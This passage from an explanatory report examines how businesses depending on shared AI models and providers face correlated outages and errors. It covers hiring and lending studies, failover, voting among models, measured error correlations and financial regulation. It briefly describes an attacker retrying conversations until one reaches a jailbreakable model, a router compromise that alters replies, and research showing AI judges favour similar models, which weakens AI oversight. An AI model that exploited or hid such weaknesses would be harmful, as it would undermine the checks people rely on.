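| The algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each has a 45.0% chance of hiring Ana, compared with 45.8% if neither does.

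Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version. However accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt even though they would do better together without it. The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its runner-up.
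- The firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking.

The effect in the example is small and occurs only when the algorithm is right between 60% and 75% of the time. If it were right more often, sharing it would beat using two recruiters. If it were right less often, a firm whose rival used it would prefer its own recruiter. The effect also requires firms to compete for the same people. It does not apply to the refund agent, because one shop's correct answer about refunds takes nothing away from another shop.

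### Do systems that share parts fail the same people?

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the harm to firms. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues test whether systems built from shared parts, such as the same training data, tend to fail the same people.

One measure of shared failure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems made independent mistakes. Suppose two systems each fail 10% of people. If their mistakes were independent, both would fail the same 1%. If both actually fail the same 3%, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 means the systems fail the same people more often than chance predicts.

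Models trained on the same people's records usually had more failures in common than models trained on different people's records from the same source. The researchers used German credit records and a US census survey, among other data, and trained separate models to make different predictions about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The two groups had almost identical error rates, so an accuracy test would have missed the difference.

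Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) gave mixed results. In one test, models had to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch failed on the same people most often, although Bommasani and colleagues had expected this of models built on the same foundation model. The reason may be that the models trained from scratch had learned only from the celebrity photographs, while the foundation model had also learned from a much larger collection.

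In text tests, the ratio was highest when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small component on top of it. Two other methods gave lower ratios that were similar to each other, even though one of them changed less than 0.1% of the foundation model's parameters. The number of parameters that systems share is therefore a poor predictor of shared failures.

These models were much smaller than the ones businesses rent today. Most customers now adapt a model by writing instructions for it, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Of the methods in the text tests, this is closest to the one with the highest ratio, though the comparison is loose.

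### What four million job applications show

Better evidence comes from pymetrics, a company whose models screened real job applicants. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics scored them with a model trained for each employer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, pymetrics advised against 41.8% of applications, and employers rarely considered those applicants further.

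Among people who applied to four positions, pymetrics's models rejected 10% from all four. Among those who applied to ten, the models rejected 4% from all ten. If each decision had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have been rejected from all four and one in 6,000 from all ten. That is a rough calculation, but the researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, is also well below the observed rates.

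Few of these people were assessed by exactly the same model twice. Employers shared 42 of the models, but applicants rarely applied to two employers that used the same one. The models still used much the same information about each person, because Pymetrics stored game results and reused them for 330 days. Poor results could therefore count against someone for most of a year.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every company matched the number expected if the companies had decided independently. The researchers suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may come from having one vendor assess everybody.

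This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Competent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates even without sharing a tool. The pymetrics study does not assess whether the games predict job performance, so it cannot show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

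The researchers also asked pymetrics to score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. People do not apply for 495 jobs, though. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely, but only to jobs similar to those they had already sought, they needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

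### A fixed number of jobs or a fixed pass mark

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm leaves more people out. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on hiring. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs. If every firm uses the same ranking, the ten lowest-ranked people are left without jobs. If every firm uses a different ranking, the firms choose different people, but ten are still left. Hedden and Raghavan note a small exception, since firms chasing the same few candidates may leave some jobs unfilled.

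The pymetrics figures are consistent with this because they measure recommendations, not jobs. When a model screens out one applicant, an employer with a vacancy usually hires another.

The argument fails when decision-makers use a fixed pass mark and have no quota. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants, and 1,000 creditworthy people apply to all ten.

| | The lenders share one model | The lenders' errors are independent |
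|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with at least one wrong refusal | 100 | About 651 |
| People refused by all ten lenders | 100 | Almost certainly none |

If the lenders' errors are independent, a person's chance of being wrongly refused by all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The total number of mistakes is the same in both columns, just as sharing cloud providers left the 20 firms' total downtime the same. But an outage ends for everyone, while the 100 people the shared model refuses can't get a loan from any of the ten lenders.

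Real lenders would fall somewhere in between. If a tenth of each lender's errors came from a cause that affected all ten lenders, about ten people in 1,000 would have no lender left. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports strong correlations among models' mistakes, so different companies' language models probably share many errors. Using different models may therefore help less than the right-hand column suggests.

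Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed pass mark excludes more people under a shared algorithm. But they object that using a fixed pass mark for hiring amounts to assuming that there are more jobs when firms use different algorithms. They think lending is roughly like hiring, because lenders have a limited amount of money to lend. If the ten lenders can fund only 900 loans between them, 100 people will go without a loan whichever models the lenders use.

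Their reply is persuasive for hiring but less so for lending, because a lender that finds more good borrowers can often raise more money. It does not apply to decisions without a quota, such as the refund agent's, because a shop does not plan to approve a set number of refunds. If a shared model tended to treat clumsy English as a sign of fraud, the same shoppers would have trouble getting refunds at every shop that used it, and no other shopper would gain a refund as a result.

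Even with a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm may change who misses out. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the algorithms available determine whether sharing one is more likely than using a mixture to shut out a whole social group. If every available algorithm had an extreme bias against some group, sharing one would certainly exclude a group, while a mixture might still give someone from each group a job. If none had such a bias, a shared algorithm could not exclude a whole group, but a mixture could do so by accident.

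### Pooling information and finding the bias

Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by another objection, that separate algorithms gather more information than one. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, where each firm had only a rough estimate of each candidate's quality. Firms that made their own estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate. But firms that averaged all their estimates and shared the result did slightly better still.

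A shared algorithm can match or beat separate ones if it combines the information they use. Hedden and Raghavan concede that this may be impractical, since someone would have to collect every hiring manager's opinions, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. They also concede that firms sharing an algorithm may be slower to discover good candidates it has underrated. In simulations of repeated hiring, firms with separate information learned more about which candidates were best than firms that shared one ordinary algorithm.

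A shared algorithm may be easier to audit, because an investigator can trace unfair results to a single ranking. When many firms use different methods, the results also depend on how those methods interact and on which firm hires first.

The pymetrics study partly supports this. Pymetrics could rerun its models on the same 939 people under identical conditions, whereas 495 hiring managers could not have reassessed them that way. The study also shows how an audit can miss a bias. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, which passes the American four-fifths rule that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's.

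The result changed when the researchers tested each position separately, using applicants who had stated their race. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 10.6% fell below the 80% standard by a statistically significant margin, and Black applicants had sent about a quarter of their applications to those positions. If these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. A similar calculation for Asian applicants gives another 29,320 applications.

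Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model, and its own researchers had found no problem in the combined figures. Guidance on New York City's 2021 law on hiring algorithms also lets a vendor pool several employers' data for a bias audit, which could hide the same pattern. The independent researchers found the pattern because pymetrics gave them individual application records under an agreement that barred the company from vetoing their work. Their access ended on 31 December 2025.

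## Does a second provider protect against both kinds of failure?

A second provider protects a business well against outages but much less well against wrong answers. The refund agent's software can detect when a provider has stopped responding and send the question elsewhere, but it usually can't detect that a quick, fluent reply is wrong. Catching a wrong answer requires comparing it with something, and another company's model often makes the same mistake.

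### Switching when a provider stops

Failover needs a signal that software can recognise without interpreting the answer. The retailer's router sends the shopper's question to provider A. If A returns an error code or doesn't respond within a time limit, the router sends the same question to provider B.

With a time limit of two seconds, the router will abandon many replies that were about to arrive, and the retailer may pay both providers for them, but with a limit of a minute, many shoppers will have closed the chat. The router also has to tell error codes apart, because B will probably reject a badly formed request just as A did.

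Suppose each provider is down 0.5% of the time, as Anthropic reported for its API in September. If the two fail independently, both are down 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or 0.0025%. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, the formula for cloud zones gives 0.1 × 0.005 + (0.9 × 0.005)², or about 0.05%.

| | No provider working | Downtime in 90 days | Refund questions unanswered |
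|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0.5% | 10.8 hours | 540 |
| Two providers, independent | 0.0025% | 3 minutes | 3 |
| Two providers, a tenth of downtime shared | 0.052% | 67 minutes | 56 |

The backup still saves the retailer nine-tenths of its downtime, but because the two providers share some causes of failure, the remaining downtime is about 20 times what it would be if they failed independently. In the ESMA model, backup providers also help greatly, but they likewise help less when providers share a host.

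Failover is riskier when the agent takes actions as well as answering questions. Suppose provider A's model tells the payment system to refund $40, and the connection drops before confirmation arrives. The request times out, so the router gives the job to provider B, whose model refunds another $40. The retailer can prevent this by giving each job a unique number and having the payment system refuse any number it has already processed.

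The backup also has to work during an outage. Instructions that the retailer tuned for one model may produce poor answers from another, and an unused account may have an expired key or a low usage limit. Sending 1% of ordinary questions to provider B, about 12 a day for the refund agent, would reveal most of these problems in advance.

### What the router cannot see

When a model gives a shopper the wrong returns period, the router still receives a normal reply on time, so it records a success and does not switch providers. Failover would therefore not have helped with the misrouted Claude answers of August 2025 or the flattering version of GPT-4o.

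Using two providers all the time exposes the retailer to the flaws of both. Suppose each provider has an independent 20% chance of making a harmful change in a given quarter. A retailer that uses one provider has a 20% chance of being affected, while one that splits its questions evenly between the two has a 36% chance, although each harmful change affects only half of its answers. The expected number of wrong answers is the same, but problems are more frequent and usually smaller.

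An attacker does better when traffic is split between providers. If a jailbreak works only on provider B's model and the router assigns each new conversation at random, the attacker can keep opening conversations until one reaches B. With an even split, the chance of reaching B's model within five attempts is 97%.

A second provider helps once someone has noticed that the answers are bad, because the retailer can send its questions to the other provider without waiting for a rollback. It can also help the retailer notice the problem. Suppose the retailer sends 200 questions a day to both models, and they normally disagree on eight. If a bad update raises that to 20, the retailer will see it within a day or two. An update that spoils 0.8% of answers, as the routing error did at first, would add fewer than two disagreements a day, which nobody would notice.

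### Why wrong answers need three copies

Long before language models existed, computer scientists worked out how many copies of a service are needed to tolerate each kind of failure. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, considers a service that runs as several identical copies, up to *t* of which may fail. In a fail-stop failure, a copy halts in a way the others can detect. In a Byzantine failure, it may do anything, including giving false answers and colluding with other faulty copies.

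A service needs *t* + 1 copies to survive *t* fail-stop failures, because one working copy is left and every answer that arrives is correct. It needs 2*t* + 1 copies to survive *t* Byzantine failures, because the correct answers must outnumber the wrong ones. To survive one failure, it therefore needs two copies if a failed copy stops answering and three if a failed copy can give wrong answers.

Two versions are enough to detect a wrong answer if there is something safe to do when they disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two such systems from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 ran two separate programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if they disagreed.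 A retailer can do the same by passing the question to a member of staff whenever two models disagree, so that staff can see errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Schneider's counts depend on two assumptions that don't always hold for language models. The first is that each failure affects only one copy, but copies of a model share any flaw in the model itself. The second is that the copies are deterministic, so healthy copies given the same requests in the same order produce the same output. Two healthy language models, however, will usually phrase the same answer differently.

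### What voting gains when models share mistakes

Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no refund questions wrong, and the retailer takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on 2.8% of the questions (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

Now suppose six of those ten percentage points come from questions that all three models get wrong. On the remaining 94% of questions, each model errs independently about 4.3% of the time, so the majority is wrong on another 0.5% of all questions, or 6.5% in total. Voting removes 35% of the errors in this case, compared with more than 70% in the first.

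| Arrangement | Errors independent | Six of ten points shared |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% wrong | 10% wrong |
| Three models, majority vote | 2.8% wrong | 6.5% wrong |
| Two models, staff decide when they disagree | 1% wrong, 18% sent to staff | 6.2% wrong, 7.7% sent to staff |

The last row assumes that staff always get the answer right. It also shows why agreement between two models can mislead. Models that share more mistakes disagree less often, so the retailer sees fewer warnings while more wrong answers get through.

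Adding voters soon stops helping. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate of a majority vote among an unlimited number of equally good models:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

α is each model's error rate, and ρ measures how correlated the models' tendencies to err are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, with inverse Φ⁻¹. With α at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the vote is wrong 3.5% of the time. An unlimited number of such models would be wrong more often than three independent ones.

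The retailer can also change how many votes it requires, since wrongly paying a $2,000 refund costs more than needlessly asking staff to review it. With three independent models, requiring all three to approve instead of two cuts wrong approvals from 2.8% of undeserving claims to 0.1%, but holds up 27% of genuine ones. If six points of each model's error rate are shared, wrong approvals fall only from 6.5% to 6.0%, and 17.5% of genuine claims are held up. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 language models on four tasks to choose such thresholds, and found that shared errors can change which threshold costs least.

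### When voting is impractical

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that voting among models helps mainly in classification, where the answer is one of a fixed set of labels. Voting can also make a classification system harder to manipulate, because the majority verdict stays the same if most of the models keep giving it however an attacker rewords the input.

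Two correct free-text replies rarely match word for word. A retailer could ask each model for the number of days in the returns period, take a vote on the answers, and then have one model write the reply. That won't work for a letter of complaint or a summary of a contract, where another model would have to judge which replies agree or which is best.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model. This happens partly because a judge that holds a misconception will accept it in another model's answer.

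A retailer can't sensibly have several models vote on an agent's whole process. After the first step, one model may have looked up the order while another has asked the shopper a question, so there is no common second step to vote on. The agent can also send a refund only once. The retailer can instead hold the vote immediately before the payment and give each model the same record of the conversation.

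Three models also cost about three times as much as one, and the shopper has to wait for at least two of them to answer. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models that judge whether answers are correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time. The panel used three times the computation to get six more judgements right in every 10,000. When judges debated, the result was never better than that of the strongest judge in the debate.

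Comparing models' answers can also reduce availability. If the refund agent replies only when two providers' models agree, it goes down whenever either provider does. If each provider is independently down 0.5% of the time, the agent is down 1.0% of the time, or 21.5 hours a quarter instead of 10.8 with one provider. With three providers, any two of which are enough, it would be down only 0.0075% of the time. A retailer with two providers can send unchecked answers while one is down, but it loses its protection against wrong answers during those hours.

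### How engineers tested independence

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having separate teams write the same program and letting the programs vote, a technique called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson tested it in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran each version on a million random test cases.

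Six of the programs never failed, and all 27 were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so the shared mistakes weren't confined to students with the same teachers. Several programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

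Knight and Leveson's result applied to one small program. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for each program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of entry test as in the original experiment. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected.

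The pooled figure makes the programs look more independent than they were, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, about three joint failures would be expected by chance, and there were 419.

Most of the shared failures came from the same geometry error. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different agents in different languages had this error.

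Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the gain came from outvoting the few very bad programs. The 5,452 trios that failed averaged about 416 failures per million and never had more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same inputs. Voting therefore protected well against one bad program but not against two programs with the same mistake.

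Ron and colleagues trace some of the other failures to ambiguity in the specification. A retailer's documents carry the same risk. If its policy gives "30 days" without specifying whether the period starts at purchase or delivery, three models may all choose the wrong reading, and changing providers won't help.

### How independent today's models are

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which is a problem for anyone who relies on comparing their answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time,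 compared with 13% by chance.

Buying from a different company made only a modest difference. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company than if they were otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by about 5.5 points when either model was one standard deviation more accurate. The strongest models, which most businesses want to buy, are therefore the most likely to make the same errors.

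Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A business that chose them as independent checks on each other would have gained almost nothing.

Goel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about capability by a more careful method. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so they measure agreement beyond what chance would produce. The measure they build on is

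κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

where *c*_obs is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is how often that would happen if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance. Their own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was. By this measure, models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

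For the yes-or-no example with six shared points, κ is about 0.57, which is plausible for strong models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two replies. It found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers, compared with 0.40 among Gemini judges, all from Google. In that comparison, switching providers did not make the judges' errors more independent.

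*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure. Spiro asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models overestimated how likely the events were.

The 0.77 figure overstates how similar the models' judgments are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models' forecasts are scored against the same outcomes. Three forecasters who answered 50% to everything would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a misconception. The models are also old, and the human range comes from other research. The result points in the same direction as the other studies, but the number is not directly comparable with theirs.

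A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes. With *N* voters and an average error correlation of ρ, it is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

At an error correlation of 0.42, three models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and at 0.77 to about 1.2. The paper is about asking one model the same mathematics problem repeatedly, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt did not make its errors more varied. A retailer should not expect much from asking one provider's model three times.

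A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each had erred independently even 30% of the time, all 15 would be wrong on about one question in 70 million.

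Correlation is probably not the only reason the vote did poorly. The 15 models presumably varied in quality, and a simple majority lets weak models outvote strong ones. The best model is also easier to identify after the test than before it. A few of the questions that all 15 models got wrong may have incorrect official answers.

### Where more independent checks come from

Errors are more independent when strong and weak models are combined. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. But weaker models also make more mistakes. If one model is wrong 5% of the time and two weaker ones are each wrong 20% of the time, all independently, the majority is wrong 5.6% of the time, slightly more often than the strong model alone. The weaker models are more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for voting.

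Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove a limit on how independent models trained on the same data can be. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background, and the data contain 1,000 people chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them has that background. In that case, every model trained on the data may reject the same qualified applicant, whether there are two models or 200. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 people. Cohen and colleagues say that redundancy gives "false security" unless the models learn from independent data.

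Extra models help more when errors come from chance events during training, such as the random starting values. Each additional model retrained on the same data can then make a joint failure much less likely, provided the training method is stable enough and each model is usually right. These are theorems about yes-or-no classifiers, and the limit describes a worst case. Cohen and colleagues did not test language models, whose training data are vastly larger, but companies that train on much the same public text share at least some gaps.

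Ghanem (2026) also argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a different vendor usually means different safety training and perhaps a different model design, but that vendors' training data typically overlap. Models in a group may even have learned from the same teacher model, which weakens the group's resistance to jailbreaks.

Ghanem's article concerns AI systems that write software and check it for security flaws, but his formula fits any pair in which one model answers and another checks:

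wrong answers that escape = (error rate × miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is the extra amount that gets through because questions that mislead the first model also tend to mislead the checker. A customer can estimate its size by comparing how often the checker misses wrong answers planted by staff with how often it misses wrong answers the first model produced. In the example with six shared points, the checker misses 10 of 100 planted wrong refund answers but 62 of 100 that the first model produced, about six times as many as the test with planted answers suggests.

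Checks that don't use a language model have different weaknesses. The refund agent's software can look up the delivery date in the order database and count the days. That program may have bugs, but there is no reason to expect it to fail on the same questions as the model. Such checks cover only what can be written as a rule, which includes much of refund handling but much less of legal advice. Where a rule is enough, it costs less than a second model and is probably a better check.

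### When the router is the weak point

The routing software can fail too. If a router is down 0.1% of the time and the two providers behind it are down simultaneously 0.052% of the time, total downtime is about 0.15%, and two-thirds of it comes from the router.

Tampering with a router is worse than downtime. In 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a router that many companies use. Such an attack doesn't require a flaw in any model, and having more providers behind the router doesn't protect against it. A router handles every question and reply, and it normally holds the keys to the customer's account with each provider, so someone who controls it could read customers' conversations, change the answers, spend the customer's money or cut off every provider at once.

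A second provider can add to the damage, because the router holds two sets of keys. The retailer can limit the loss by setting a spending cap on each key and testing router updates before installing them. It can also keep a direct connection to one provider for days when the router is down. But that connection is another form of failover, and the retailer's software gets no signal to switch if the router quietly alters replies.

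## Do regulators and insurers treat the two kinds of failure separately?

Regulators and insurers mostly treat outages and shared model flaws separately, largely because they wrote their rules at different times for different problems. Financial regulators supervise some technology suppliers directly to prevent outages. For wrong answers, they mostly hold each bank responsible for the models it uses, while the EU regulates the developers of the most powerful models. Insurers cover some outages under cyber policies and have started to exclude AI errors from other policies. A provider's answers could get slightly worse for a month without triggering any of these rules or policies.

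### Laws about services that stop

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 2025. They must report major incidents and, at least once a year, test the systems behind their critical functions. Larger companies selected by supervisors must also undergo simulated attacks by specialists at least every three years. Companies need exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions, so that they can leave a failing supplier without interrupting their own services.

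DORA covers more than outages. It defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a company's systems and harms either the company's services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. But "integrity" has close to its narrow legal meaning, that nobody has altered or damaged the data. If a bank's fraud-detection model starts to miss fraud after an update, the data may be intact. A lawyer could argue that the update harmed the bank's services, but the bank would first have to notice the problem. The criteria for a major incident, which include the number of clients affected and the length of the downtime, are also much easier to apply to an outage than to a model flaw.

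Supervisors can oversee the most important suppliers directly. On 18 November 2025 the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets published their first list of these suppliers, based partly on registers of financial companies' technology contracts (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 companies on the list supply cloud computing, data centres, networks and specialised financial technology (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025). They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*).

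Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on that list. Google and Microsoft develop models, but they also sell cloud computing to much of the financial sector. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud depends on a designated company, while a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic may not.

The UK's regime for critical third parties also grew out of concern about cloud computing. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, has monitored reliance on cloud providers since 2018, according to HM Treasury (2024). In 2021 it concluded that relying on a few suppliers could increase risk unless regulators had more direct oversight of their resilience. In 2023 Parliament gave the Treasury power to designate critical suppliers.

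Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, said in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the regime is meant to manage risks from "a failure in, or disruption to" a supplier's services. She was responding to a parliamentary committee that wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. She said the Treasury could designate an AI provider if the failure or disruption of its services threatened financial stability.

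The Treasury first designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and oversight began on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). As under DORA, the first group contained cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. Oversight covers only services that are systemic to finance, and the Treasury can add more suppliers, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). Financial companies remain responsible for the risks of using any supplier. The Bank also expects important suppliers outside the regime to be resilient, according to the trade body UK Finance.

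### Rules about what models do

The EU's AI Act regulates models themselves. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had extra duties. A model presumably belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. Under Article 55, the developers must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
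- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrections;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Act's definition of systemic risk comes close to describing monoculture. It covers risks from the most advanced models that can spread at scale through products built on them and that have a significant effect, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

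Article 55 clearly covers jailbreaks, because adversarial tests look for them. It may also cover a bias that affects job applicants at many companies, since discrimination concerns fundamental rights. But a serious incident must involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An ordinary fall in accuracy, such as three weeks of slightly worse answers about refunds, would meet none of these conditions, and neither would most outages.

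Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, doubt that existing rules do enough about risks to the financial system. They argue that the AI Act and companies' own policies focus on protecting individuals and shielding companies from legal liability. They wrote for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system. The board's usual tools, such as bank capital rules, do not apply to AI providers, because these are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU.

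Enforcing the AI Act could cause an outage. The Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which would stop its harmful answers but also cut off every customer, much as the American order did with Fable 5. Article 55 does not require the developer to keep a replacement ready.

Bank supervisors treat wrong answers as part of model risk, an older category covering the chance that a bank loses money or harms customers by relying on a faulty or misused model. The Bank of England's 2023 principles for managing model risk deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Breeden. In theory the principles cover integrity failures well, but each bank checks only its own models. In the example of ten lenders that share one model, each lender would find that it wrongly refused 10% of creditworthy applicants and might consider that acceptable, but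 none would discover that all ten had refused the same 100 people.

Banks also have trouble checking models they don't control. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (February 2026) record concerns that suppliers change models at short notice and that banks have little information about performance changes or update schedules. The consortium includes regulators, financial companies and AI specialists, and its members' views are not the Bank's policy.

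### How financial authorities describe concentration

Financial authorities usually list the two problems separately but blur the distinction when they explain how the damage would spread. Cecchetti and colleagues rank "concentration and entry barriers" second and "model uniformity" third among the features of AI that could threaten the financial system. Their top-ranked feature is the difficulty of monitoring AI, which makes both problems harder to manage.

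They link concentration to single points of failure and to the cost of changing providers after a software glitch or ransomware attack. They link model uniformity to flaws or corrupted data updates that make many institutions fail at once, and to similar reactions to news that make market swings larger. They note that uniformity is older than AI, since four suppliers already have more than half the market for financial risk-management systems.

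The categories overlap in several places. Cecchetti and colleagues also say that concentration leads institutions to take similar risks, which is an effect of similar models rather than of outages. They use the faulty CrowdStrike update as an example of a service with too few suppliers, but customers could have bought security software elsewhere, and more suppliers would not have restarted the machines that had already crashed.

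Cecchetti and colleagues also describe how a model's wrong answers could lead to a sudden stop in its use. People abandon algorithms quickly after seeing them make mistakes, so if a flaw in a widely used model became public, many institutions might drop it on the same day and sell what they had bought based on its output. In a market, the discovery could therefore do more damage than the flaw. They do not estimate how likely this is. The scenario depends on institutions finding out at the same time, whereas customers noticed the documented quality faults gradually.

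The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee divides its work on AI into four areas, which Breeden lists as banks' and insurers' core decisions, financial markets, operational risks from AI providers, and cyberattacks. Outages fall mainly under operational risks, and shared errors mainly under core decisions and financial markets, where the Bank is also using simulations to study whether AI trading agents would all move in the same direction.

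The most explicit separation is in the June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). One working group distinguished visible risks, such as an outage that spreads trouble within minutes, from invisible ones, such as correlated errors that build up gradually and may appear only when someone compares companies. It suggested that supervisors ask whether the whole system can detect and contain such behaviour, as well as whether each company uses AI safely. Another group proposed a common procedure for novel AI systems, which begins by identifying the type of failure.

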